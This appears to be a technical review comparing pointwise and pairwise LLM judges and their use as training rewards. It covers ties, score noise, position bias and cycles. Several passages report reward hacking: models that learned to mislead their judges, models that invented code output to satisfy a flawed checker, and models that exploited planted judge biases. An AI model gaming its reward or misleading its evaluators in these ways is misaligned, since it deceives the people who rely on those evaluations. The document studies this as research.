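A pointwise judge scores each response separately, so the order of the two responses can't affect the scores, but the scores can tie. If a judge used all 101 possible scores from 0.0 to 10.0 equally often, two unrelated responses would tie about 1% of the time. Real judges use far fewer scores. J1's 32-billion-parameter judge mostly gives scores between 8 and 10, and the 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge ties on 13.7% of PPE Correctness pairs.

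Scores also vary from one sample to the next. Suppose a judge gives response X an 8 in 60% of samples and a 7 in the rest, and gives response Y an 8 in 40% and a 7 in the rest. If the judge scores each response once, X wins 36% of the time, Y wins 16%, and they tie 48%. A pointwise judge can therefore reverse its choice when someone runs it again, even though swapping the order of the responses has no effect.

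The reward also doesn't fix what a score means. A judge that gives two essays 9 and 8 and two maths solutions 4 and 3 earns the full reward on both pairs if the order is right. This doesn't matter when choosing between answers to the same prompt, but a developer who keeps every response that scores above 7 would keep both essays and discard both maths solutions, even if the solutions were just as good.

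There is also an incentive to avoid ties, which follows from the reward rule if a tie earns 0. Suppose the judge can't tell which of two responses is better. It gives one of them the score *s*, and the other gets *t*. The first response is equally likely to be the better or the worse one, so the expected reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}P(t < s) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(t > s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[1 - P(t = s)]$$

The best choice of *s* is whichever score the other response is least likely to get. Training should therefore spread the scores out even on pairs where the judge can't tell which response is better, and a random difference of 0.1 is enough to avoid a tie. So a falling tie rate, like a falling flip rate, isn't evidence of better judgment.

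### J1's two formats on the same pairs

A pointwise judge can score the better response in a pair higher, score the worse one higher, or give both the same score. If a coin toss settles the ties, the judge's accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly plus half the share it ties. This corresponds to a pairwise judge's average accuracy.

| Judge and benchmark | Format | Right | Flips or ties | Wrong | Accuracy |
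|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, PPE Correctness | Pairwise | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% | 58.8% |
| 8B, PPE Correctness | Pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 36.8% | 58.5% |
| 70B, PPE Correctness | Pairwise | 61.2% | 21.9% | 16.9% | 72.6% |
| 70B, PPE Correctness | Pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% | 21.3% | 71.9% |
| 32B, PPE Correctness | Pairwise | 65.2% | 14.5% | 20.3% | 74.4% |
| 32B, PPE Correctness | Pointwise | 69.3% | 13.0% | 17.7% | 75.8% |
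| 8B, JudgeBench | Pairwise | 42.0% | 27.7% | 30.3% | 57.3% |
| 8B, JudgeBench | Pointwise | 57.7% | 8.0% | 34.3% | 61.7% |

("Right" and "wrong" mean in both orders for pairwise judges. The "wrong" column is calculated. Pairwise accuracy is the mean of the published accuracies in the two orders, and pointwise accuracy counts ties as half right.)

On PPE Correctness, the 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge gets 14.7 percentage points more pairs right than the pairwise judge, but also 12.7 points more wrong. It picks a winner in pairs where the pairwise judge would change its answer if the order of the responses were swapped, but those picks are only slightly better than chance.

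Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the pointwise format is more accurate when a pairwise judge has to be right in both orders, and that the pairwise format is more accurate when it reads each pair in one random order. For the second conclusion, they count every tie as an error. The 70-billion-parameter pairwise judge then scores 72.9% in one order and the pointwise judge scores 65.0%, a difference of 7.9 points. If ties count as half right and both orders are averaged, the pairwise judge leads by 0.7 points.

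The comparison also depends on how accuracy is calculated. With the formula C + F/2, the pairwise judges' accuracies are slightly lower than the published ones, at 57.5% for 8 billion parameters and 72.2% for 70 billion. The pointwise judge would then lead by one percentage point at the smaller size and trail by 0.3 points at the larger, so neither format has a clear lead at these sizes.

At 32 billion parameters, the pointwise judge leads by 1.4 points, more than sampling error would explain with 12,700 pairs. However, the pairwise judge was right in exactly one order on 18.4% of pairs, but changed its choice when the order was swapped on only 14.5%. On the other 3.9%, it may have given no usable verdict in one of the orders. If those missing verdicts earned half credit, as ties do for the pointwise judge, the pairwise judge's accuracy would rise to about 75.4%, closing most of the gap.

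The JudgeBench results are less stable. At 8 billion parameters, the pointwise judge leads by 4.4 points, but with 350 pairs the standard error of that difference is around 3 points. At 70 billion, both judges are right on 60.0% of pairs. When flips and ties earn half credit, the pairwise judge scores higher because it flips more often than the pointwise judge ties. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters improved the pointwise judge by 11.2 points on PPE Correctness but only 2.3 on JudgeBench, so the smaller judge's JudgeBench score may be partly luck.

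#### Training one judge in both formats

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on the pairwise and pointwise tasks together. The judge reads and scores two responses at a time in the pairwise task and one in the pointwise task. Users can run the trained judge either way.

| 32B judge on PPE Correctness | Right | Flips or ties | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
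| Pairwise, trained separately | 65.2% | 14.5% | 20.3% | 74.4% |
| Pairwise, trained jointly | 67.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% | 76.5% |
| Pointwise, trained separately | 69.3% | 13.0% | 17.7% | 75.8% |
| Pointwise, trained jointly | 70.6% | 10.5% | 18.9% | 75.9% |

Whitehouse and colleagues' 2026 conference poster presents joint training as an improvement in both formats. It did improve pairwise judging, where accuracy rose by 2.1 points even though the judge changed its verdict more often than before when the two responses were swapped. The share of pairs it got wrong in both orders fell by 4.3 points, and it probably now gets some of those pairs right in only one order.

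For pointwise judging, joint training mostly removed ties, without making the judge better at telling the better response from the worse one. Ties fell by 2.5 points, of which 1.3 became correct judgments and 1.2 became wrong ones, about the split that random guessing would produce. The higher accuracy in the published table therefore reflects fewer ties, not better discrimination.

### Why averaging helps scores so much

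The simplest way to reduce noise in the scores is to average several of them. In the earlier example, X scores 7.6 on average and Y scores 7.4. If the judge scores each response once and breaks ties by coin toss, it picks X 60% of the time. Averaging 32 scores for each response raises that to about 95%.

Whitehouse and colleagues tried this with 32 samples on PPE Correctness. In the same test, they took a majority vote over 32 verdicts from the pairwise judge, with the two responses shown in only one order.

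| J1 judge | Pointwise, one score | Pointwise, average of 32 | Pairwise, one verdict | Pairwise, majority of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 58.5% | 60.7% | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| 70B | 71.9% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 73.7% |

(The single-score column counts ties as half right.)

In the paper, averaging scores improves the 70-billion-parameter judge's decisions by about 3 points. The judge rises from 65.0% to 74.8%, but settling its ties at random would already have brought it to 71.9%. The pairwise judge gained less from voting, only 0.8 points. This may be partly because a majority vote discards how strongly the judge prefers one response, while an average of scores retains it.

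The 70-billion-parameter figures appear to contain a misprint. In the other rows, the overall score is the mean of the five subject scores, but here the overall score is 74.8% and the five scores average 77.8%. The coding score of 81.9%, up from 60.7% without averaging, stands out, and a value near 67% would bring the mean to 74.8%.

Averaging 32 scores for each of two responses takes 64 calls, twice as many as collecting 32 pairwise verdicts. The calls are shorter, though, and a developer can reuse each response's average in any number of comparisons.

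### Pointwise judges since J1

#### IRPM compares groups of scores

In J1, a score's reward can depend on a single sampled score for the other response. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) reduced the role of luck by comparing each score with a group of scores for the other response. Their judge writes a critique and a score four times for each response. In the version they prefer, a score for the better response earns +1 if it is above the worse response's average score, and −1 if not. A score for the worse response earns +1 if it is below the better response's average.

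Suppose the judge scores the better response 8, 7, 7 and 6 (average 7) and the worse one 7, 6, 6 and 5 (average 6). The 6 in the first group and the 7 in the second earn −1, and the other six scores earn +1. GRPO normalises the rewards within each group, so each rollout that earned +1 has an advantage of +0.58 and each that earned −1 has an advantage of −1.73. Training therefore makes the two evaluations that put the responses too close together less likely.

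Song and colleagues derive this from the Bradley–Terry model's probability that the better response wins, using the two scores as the strengths. Since a reasoning judge's scores vary between samples, they sample four scores for each response and average the probability over all 16 pairs. Training collapsed when they used this average itself as the reward. The reward keeps growing after the order is right, from 0.88 for a gap of 2 points to 0.98 for a gap of 4. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies even small differences in reward, so training kept pushing the judge's scores toward the ends of the scale. Rewarding only the correct order, whatever the gap, avoided this.

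Song and colleagues trained the judge on about 21,000 human-labelled pairs. They dropped pairs on which annotators had only a slight preference, which raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's average on two benchmarks by 2.2 points. Requiring a score gap of at least one point for pairs labelled "much better" raised it by another 1.1 points. Having the judge output a score without a critique lowered the average by 2.4 points. GPT-5 predicted the scores from 2,000 of the critiques, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the real scores, so the scores largely follow from the written reasoning.

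A judge can find errors without a second response for comparison, as one published example shows. A multiple-choice question asks for the wavelength of a photon with a given frequency. The response first gives the right option but then multiplies by the frequency instead of dividing, gets 142 nanometres and ends on the wrong option. The judge found the faulty step, worked out that the answer should be about 635 nanometres, noted that the response contradicted itself, and gave it a score of 2.0.

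Song and colleagues' most useful test for comparing formats trains the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same pairs as a scalar reward model, a pointwise judge and a pairwise judge:

| Training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| IRPM (pointwise) | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Pairwise reasoning judge | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |

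The pointwise and pairwise reasoning judges each score higher on one benchmark, but the scoring rules may differ. Song and colleagues give IRPM, the pointwise judge, half credit for ties. If they followed JudgeBench's usual rule, they counted the pairwise judge as wrong whenever its verdict changed after the two responses were swapped. In that case, its average accuracy across the two orders is higher than 71.1%.

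The same problem affects the claim that IRPM beats the jointly trained J1 on JudgeBench, by 74.6% to 71.4%. J1's figure is its consistent accuracy, while IRPM's includes half credit for the 9.0% of pairs it tied. IRPM scored the better response strictly higher on only 70.1% of pairs, so J1 is slightly ahead on equal terms.

With an 8-billion-parameter model and the same total number of training rollouts, the pairwise judge scored higher than the pointwise judge at every group size, by 0.9 to 1.9 points on the average of RM-Bench and JudgeBench. This is modest evidence that comparing two responses gives somewhat better choices than scoring them separately when each judge runs once.

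Averaging eight scores per response raised the 32-billion-parameter IRPM judge's average across four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4% and cut its tie rate from 8.2% to 0.47%. Breaking ties explains only part of the improvement, though Song and colleagues name the high tie rate as a key reason why averaging works. On RM-Bench, 5.1% of pairs were tied and already earned half credit, so settling all of them correctly would have added at most 2.6 points, but the actual gain was 5.2 points. Averaging must also have corrected pairs that the judge had scored in the wrong order, so many single-score errors come from noise.

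#### CE-RM fixes the criteria first

J1's pointwise judge sets a new standard for an ideal answer each time it reads a response. Two responses to the same prompt can therefore be judged by different standards, which may account for the difference in their scores. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a judge that first writes criteria from the prompt alone, then applies them to every response. It scores each response from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. In early tests, steps of 0.1 often produced scores with little basis in the evidence.

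They first tried the idea on an untrained model, Qwen3-Max, in three versions:

| Benchmark | Responses per prompt | No explicit criteria | New criteria for each response | Shared criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2 | 90.0% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 4 | 76.7% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
| RM-Bench | 6 | 79.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |

Sharing the criteria helped more on benchmarks with more responses to judge, as we would expect if inconsistent standards are the problem. But the benchmarks also differ in other ways, and three are too few to establish a trend.

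CE-RM's training rewards the criteria as well as the scores. For each pair, the judge writes four sets of criteria and uses each set to evaluate both responses twice, which gives four comparisons per set. The reward for a set of criteria is the share of those comparisons in which the better response scores higher. The reward for an evaluation of the better response is the share of the other response's scores that are lower. For an evaluation of the worse response, it is the share that are higher. GRPO compares criteria only with other criteria, and evaluations only with evaluations of the same response.

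The judge has 4 billion parameters, and its reinforcement learning used about 5,700 pairs, after a short stage of imitating Qwen3-Max. Hu and colleagues measured how much its scores varied over four samples, either with one set of criteria or with a new set each time:

| Judge | Variance, same criteria | Variance, new criteria | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.621 | 1.423 | 72.8% |
| After imitation | 0.482 | 0.893 | 76.5% |
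| After reinforcement learning | 0.181 | 0.441 | 81.1% |

(Averages over RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.)

In the untrained model, writing new criteria more than doubled the variance of the score, so the choice of criteria was the larger source of noise. Training reduced noise from both sources, and accuracy rose by 8.3 points. The accuracy gain matters because a judge that gave every response a 7 would also have no variance. Some of the gain came from better criteria, since the final judge's accuracy was 80.0% when it used criteria written by the version trained only by imitation.

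Averaging four scores per response still helped the trained judge, raising its accuracy from 69.7% to 75.0% on PPE Correctness and from 73.7% to 76.3% on JudgeBench. Hu and colleagues note that these tests don't handle ties explicitly, so part of the gain comes from removing ties that had counted as errors.

CE-RM is presented as better than much larger pairwise judges, but the judges had different training data and starting models. The results also depend on who runs the test. RRM-32B, a pairwise judge, scores 67.9% on PPE Correctness in Hu and colleagues' run and 75.3% in Song and colleagues' table of published results. This 7.4-point difference is larger than most of the differences between formats.

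#### PaTaRM and a judge that runs code

PaTaRM, also from 2026, trains a pointwise judge from pairs too. Song and colleagues say it aims to bring the pairwise training signal closer to the way people use a pointwise judge, while their own method, IRPM, aims to reduce the computation that comparisons require. The results are similar. With 8 billion parameters, PaTaRM scores 78.7% on RM-Bench and 84.3% on RewardBench, against 77.9% and 85.7% for IRPM.

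*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* trains a code-running judge on single responses, pairs and longer lists. The 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge reaches 70.3% on PPE Correctness, slightly above IRPM's 68.7%, and 67.5% on JudgeBench, slightly below IRPM's 70.0%. The lack of a larger lead is surprising, because running code is an obvious advantage on some of these questions.

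### What a second response adds

The argument for comparison is that a second response gives the judge something to measure the first against. If two solutions to a maths problem end in different numbers, at least one is wrong, and the judge can look for the step where they diverge. A judge that reads a single confident but mistaken solution has no conflicting answer to alert it to the error.

The jointly trained J1 shows this effect within one model, giving two responses scores that are further apart when it reads them together than when it reads them separately. Whitehouse and colleagues attribute this to training, since only the pairwise task contrasts the responses directly. A wider gap means fewer ties, but it is only useful if the right response gets the higher score, and the judge's pairwise and pointwise accuracy differ by less than a point.

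*MENLO* (2025), which evaluates how native-like model responses sound in 47 languages, reports that judges do substantially better when they see two responses together than when they score each one alone. Its judges grade responses on a five-point scale, so the benefit seems to come from reading both responses rather than from picking a winner instead of giving scores. This makes sense for a quality like naturalness, because it is easier to hear which of two responses sounds more natural than to define an absolute standard.

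J1 also suggests that output format matters little. Whitehouse and colleagues trained three 8-billion-parameter pairwise judges that differed only in whether they ended with a verdict, two scores, or both. On the two parts of PPE combined, they scored 59.8%, 60.2% and 59.5%, respectively. The largest difference was on FollowBenchEval, a test of following detailed constraints, where the verdict-only judge was right in both orders on 48.3% of pairs and the judge that gave a verdict and scores on 41.0%. That benchmark has only 205 pairs, so the gap is 15 pairs.

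### What a second response distracts from

The argument against comparison is that it draws attention to any difference between two responses, including differences that don't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with two Llama and two Qwen general-purpose models. The models either compared two responses in both orders, with the results combined, or scored each response from 1 to 7.

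Researchers recorded which response the judge preferred in each MT-Bench pair. Another model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Pairwise judges switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time, while judges that scored one response at a time switched only about 9% of the time. Larger models were no more resistant to these changes. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 42.5% of pairs when the losing response became more assertive, compared with 33.3% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

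In a second experiment, judges assessed only how well two responses followed formatting instructions. Both responses followed all the instructions equally well, so the correct result was a tie. Pointwise judges gave both responses the same score on 85% to 93% of pairs, while pairwise judges declared a tie on only 2% to 7%, although the prompt offered that option.

A coarse scale explains some of this. A judge that gave every response a 5 would never switch in the first experiment and would always tie in the second, so a judge can do well on both tests without distinguishing between responses. Tripathi and colleagues say that the first experiment measures changes in preference, not accuracy. The rewriting model, o3-mini, was also stronger than the chatbots that wrote most of the MT-Bench responses, and it may have improved some answers while changing their tone. Their table has no neutral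 rewrite to show how often judges would switch anyway.

The second experiment is harder to dismiss, because the pairwise judges had clear instructions, the option to declare a tie, and no real difference to find. It shows that a forced or habitual preference can depend on tone alone. A model trained on such preferences would learn to produce the preferred tone.

However, these four judges were not trained to judge with reinforcement learning, and a correctness reward penalises a preference for assertive wording whenever the assertive response is worse. RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a judge, gives some idea of what happens after training. In the comparison by Song and colleagues, the pairwise judge scored 84.3% on RM-Bench and the pointwise judge scored 79.6%, but averaging eight scores raised the pointwise judge to 84.8%. These results suggest that style did not easily mislead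 the pairwise judge, and that noise was the larger problem for the pointwise judge.

### When scores and verdicts disagree

In Tripathi and colleagues' second experiment, the same judge that gave two responses equal scores usually picked a winner when it saw them together. The scores may be too coarse to reflect a real difference, or the judge may prefer one response when neither is better.

Some researchers try to make a judge's individual scores agree with its pairwise choices. *FairJudge* rewards the judge for matching reference scores, and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* penalizes scores that contradict the judge's own ranking, such as when it scores response A higher but names B the winner. Like other rewards for agreement, this penalty doesn't help the judge find the better response.

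A developer with a jointly trained judge can run it in both pairwise and pointwise formats and send the pairs on which they disagree to a person or a stronger model. This misses errors that both formats make, and J1's published results give each format's accuracy but not how often they make the same mistake.

### Order effects within a scoring prompt

A judge that scores one response at a time can still have to choose from a list. Many scoring prompts include a rubric that describes what each score means, and the judge has to pick one description, much as in a multiple-choice question. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of those descriptions affects the score.

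The test used five-point rubrics in ten orderings, with each score appearing twice in each position. A judge that ignored position would choose each one 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was nearly even. The direction of the bias depends on the model, so no single ordering suits all judges.

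Unlike position bias in a comparison, this bias can't favour a response for coming first, because the judge sees the rubric in the same order for every response. It can still push all the scores toward one part of the scale, where more of them will tie, and it can affect some responses more than others. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that changing the order of the rubric changed which response ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. A small shift can change the winner when scores are nearly equal, so this range partly reflects how close the responses were.

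When a prompt asks for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. J1's pointwise prompt avoids the first problem by asking for a number without describing each possible score. IRPM's prompt describes five bands, always from excellent to critical failure, and CE-RM's judge works through a list of criteria. Order could affect the scores in both, although the six judges in the experiment were general models without special training for judging, and three of them had fewer than 21 billion parameters.

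Shuffling the rubric and averaging the scores can reduce position bias. Scores averaged over ten different orderings agreed better with human ratings than scores averaged over ten repetitions of one ordering in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly for judges with a strong bias. Balanced orderings did no better than random ones. For judges that benefited, three orderings gave about two thirds of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85%. A developer who already averages several scores to reduce noise and ties can shuffle the rubric between samples without running the judge more times.

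The number of calls matters more when a judge supplies rewards during training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training a model with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise one, so a pointwise judge could score each response several times in the same amount of time.

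## Do these judges make good rewards for training other models?

These judges can make good rewards, but a good score on a test set doesn't guarantee that they will. Some models have improved with rewards from judges like these, while others learned to mislead the judge. No published study seems to isolate how a judge's consistency affects the model it trains.

The judge stays fixed while it is used to train another model. That model writes a group of responses to each prompt, often eight, and the judge's scores or verdicts determine their rewards. GRPO then makes the highly rewarded responses more likely. With a pairwise judge, a response's reward is usually its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins against the rest of the group.

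### Random errors and learnable errors

If a judge's verdict on a pair changes with the order of the responses, shuffling the order makes each response win half the time. This adds noise to the reward but doesn't push the trained model in any particular direction. If the judge is instead wrong in both orders on many pairs for the same reason, such as a preference for long answers, the trained model can learn to write what the judge wrongly prefers.

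Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. A systematic error also depends on some other property of the response. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a share ρ⁺ of bad responses and wrongly rejects a share ρ⁻ of good ones. If the errors are random, the average reward for a good response exceeds that for a bad one by

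$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

When a pairwise judge with average accuracy A compares a better and a worse response, both error rates are 1 − A, so J equals 2A − 1, which is the judge's discrimination, C − W. Removing flips without raising A therefore leaves the average difference in reward unchanged but replaces some of the noise with errors that always favour the same response.

The trained model can't easily exploit position bias, because it doesn't control the order in which the judge reads the responses, but the bias can still add a lot of noise to the rewards. Suppose eight responses are equally good, the judge always picks the first one it reads, and the program always shows the lower-numbered response first. Response 1 wins all seven of its comparisons and response 8 wins none, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1.53 and −1.53 even though they are equally good. Judging every pair in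 both orders would give all eight responses a win rate of one half and an advantage of zero. Shuffling the pairs, as Xu, Liu and colleagues do when collecting rewards, brings the win rates closer together, but GRPO magnifies the remaining differences when it divides by the standard deviation.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted errors in a checker for arithmetic problems and trained small models on its rewards. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. A model can say "Certainly" and still solve the problem, but models rewarded for "python" learned to write code and invent its output.

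The checker's initial error rate didn't predict how much harm its errors did. In another test, the checker accepted answers close to the right one. Accepting them on only one side did more harm than accepting them on both, although it let through fewer wrong answers at the start.

Random errors can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed. Most of this evidence comes from checkers that mark answers right or wrong, so it may not fully apply to judges that compare essays. In one study of judges with planted biases, though, trained models exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps.

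### The cost of comparing every pair

Scoring a group of G responses takes G calls to the judge. Comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2 calls, or twice that in both orders:

| Responses per prompt | One score each | Every pair once | Every pair in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |
| 24 | 24 | 276 | 552 |

Comparing every pair in a group of eight responses in both orders takes 56 calls, which is enough to score each response separately seven times.

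Comparing each response with one fixed reference response takes fewer judge calls than comparing every pair. A group of eight needs 8 calls, or 16 if each comparison is run in both orders. Some benchmarks use the same method. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranks 22 models on 750 prompts with 16,500 comparisons against a fixed model, instead of 173,250 comparisons between all pairs.

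Comparing responses with a fixed reference doesn't show which is better when both beat it. In a group of eight, if each response has a 90% chance of winning, all eight will win 43% of the time, and GRPO will get no training signal from the group. If each has a 50% chance, all eight will get the same verdict less than 1% of the time. A reference that works well early in training may therefore become too weak as the model improves.

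Another option is to compare each response with only a few others. This keeps the comparisons within the group, but a good response can get a low reward because it happened to be compared with the best one. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) chooses the comparisons by tournament, which takes 21 judge calls per prompt instead of the 28 needed to compare all pairs. Training took 67.8 hours instead of 88.6, and the trained model scored 52.3 on long-form writing tasks, compared with 46.3 for all pairs and 39.0 for separate scores. The tournament gave a better model even though it used fewer comparisons, so the way it turns wins into rewards may matter more than the number of calls.

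Scoring each response separately also has a drawback, because tied responses earn the same reward. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt were tied.

### Models that learned to mislead their judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, published in March 2026 by researchers at Meta and Yale, tests whether judges that do well on benchmarks also train good models. The researchers treated the judgments of one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and called it the gold-standard judge. They used its judgments to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The smaller judges then supplied the rewards for training three other models, and the gold-standard judge graded those models' responses to 1,000 new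 prompts.

The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, then trained with GRPO. A pointwise judge gave scores from 0 to 9. If its score was *ŝ* and the gold-standard score was *s*, it earned

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

The pointwise judge earned a reward of 0.95 when its score was two points off the gold-standard judge's. The pairwise judge earned 1 for choosing the same response as the gold-standard judge and 0 for choosing the other. Both kinds of judge lost a point for an invalid output. For comparison, the researchers also trained judges that gave scores or verdicts without reasoning.

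To reduce ties between rewards from the pointwise judges, the program averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. A judge that gave 60% probability to a score of 8 and 40% to a score of 7 would produce a reward of 7.6.

Models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned nearly the highest possible reward from those judges, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the decline. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores rose too, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps.

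When the researchers read the outputs, they found that Llama-3.1-8B had learned to mislead the judge instead of answering better. The same approach worked on GPT-4.1, which they used as the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
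| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pointwise judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |

The model trained with the pairwise judge scored higher on hard prompts, but this doesn't show that the judge gave better rewards. The model may have become better at misleading GPT-4.1, which also compares pairs. The pairwise judge also had 8 billion parameters, while the pointwise judge had 4 billion.

A judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge poorly predicted how well it would work in training. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold-standard judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect), yet only models trained with the reasoning judge received high scores from the gold-standard judge. The pairwise judge matched the gold-standard verdict on 94.8% of pairs, but those pairs didn't include the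 unusual outputs that a model learns to produce after hundreds of training steps.

A swap test wouldn't detect a misleading response that won in both positions. The researchers rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions to target the misleading outputs, but the judge still failed to recognise them.

Training with the pairwise judge took roughly six times as long, so the researchers didn't run larger experiments with it. Comparing every pair in a group of eight responses takes only 3.5 times as many calls as scoring each one. The rest of the difference may come from longer prompts and reasoning, or from judging each pair in both orders, which their formula for the win rate allows.

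### Contradictory comparisons

A pairwise judge can be inconsistent even if swapping the order of two responses never changes its verdict. It might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Judge*, found such cycles in up to 6.7% of sets of four responses, with an average of 4.9% across the judges they tested.

The method removes the cycles before training. It treats each verdict as an arrow from the winner to the loser and deletes the fewest arrows needed to break every cycle. Each response's reward is then its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

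Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. Ordinary win rates give A, B and C the same reward. Deleting C's win over A breaks the cycle and gives A a score of 2, B 1, C 0 and D −3. Deleting either of the other two verdicts in the cycle would also break it, but would put B or C first. The method makes the ranking consistent, but in this example the verdicts don't show which of the three responses is best.

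Removing cycles improved the trained models slightly. On Arena-Hard, Qwen3-14B scored 52.7, compared with 51.4 using ordinary win rates. Qwen3-8B, trained with a method related to GRPO, rose from 51.8 to 52.3, but its score on a writing benchmark fell from 8.37 to 8.32. Each result is the highest score at any point in two training runs, so chance can inflate it, and differences of about a point are hard to trust. Breaking the cycles at random gave 51.6, compared with 51.2 for ordinary win rates in the same test.

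Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B with four different prompts for the judge, which they number P2 to P5:

| Judge prompt | Judge's accuracy | Sets with a cycle | Arena-Hard, ordinary win rates | Arena-Hard, cycles removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 85.7% | 6.7% | 51.0 | 51.6 |
| P3 | 82.0% | 5.7% | 50.0 | 51.1 |
| P4 | 76.8% | 2.3% | 51.4 | 52.0 |
| P5 | 84.2% | 6.3% | 51.2 | 52.7 |

With ordinary win rates, the least accurate prompt produced the best model, and it also had the fewest cycles. This is weak evidence that consistency matters more than accuracy, because the scores differ by only 1.4 points and accuracy and the cycle rate had a correlation of 0.98. Ties could explain that correlation. A tie adds no arrow, so it can't be part of a cycle, but it also counts as a failure to pick the better response. More ties would therefore lower both the cycle rate and accuracy.

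### An image judge that learns from pairs but gives scores

Some developers avoid these problems by using a pointwise judge for the rewards. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, trained a 9-billion-parameter judge for generated and edited images. It writes a checklist for each image, marks every item, and gives a score from 0 to 10. Like IRPM, it is trained on pairs, with each score compared to the other image's average score, but it sees only one image at a time when supplying rewards.

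Bai and colleagues argue that a judge whose choice changes with the order of the images would give contradictory rewards for the same pair. When they swapped the two images on MMRB2, Qwen3.5-9B changed its choice on 54.7% of pairs, although its accuracy was almost the same in both orders (51.3% and 51.5%). The larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B changed its choice on 25.5%.

They also cite the computation required, since they trained image models with groups of 16 or 24 images. They rejected fixed references and sparse comparisons because an image's reward would then depend on which images the program compared it with.

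The scores were useful rewards. The image model BAGEL improved from 75.6 to 81.4 on a test of following long prompts, and from 3.37 to 3.91 on an image-editing benchmark. But Bai and colleagues didn't train the same models with a pairwise judge, so these results don't show that separate scores work better than pairwise comparisons. The judge still gave tied scores to 12.2% and 20.7% of pairs on two image-generation benchmarks, down from 40.9% and 56.6% for the untrained model.

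### Does consistency matter by itself?

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on pointwise judges. Its judges checked medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria, either marking each criterion true or false or rating it from 0 to 10. The ratings were more repeatable than the true-or-false marks in seven of eight settings. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings were less accurate in all four settings, but using them as rewards produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons.

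The ratings also produced fewer tied rewards in every setting, which gave GRPO more to learn from, so the benefit may not come from their consistency. In the same experiments, true-or-false verdicts without a written critique were the most repeatable, but they produced the best model in only 3 of 16 settings, while verdicts followed by a critique did so in 12. This counts against repeatability as the explanation.

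None of these studies varies only the judge's consistency and then measures the trained model. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a design that would suit this, but it tests whether correcting a scalar reward model's biases improves the model trained with it. The runs in each pair share a starting model, prompts and schedule, and differ only in the part of the reward model that produces the score. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, evaluates the results.

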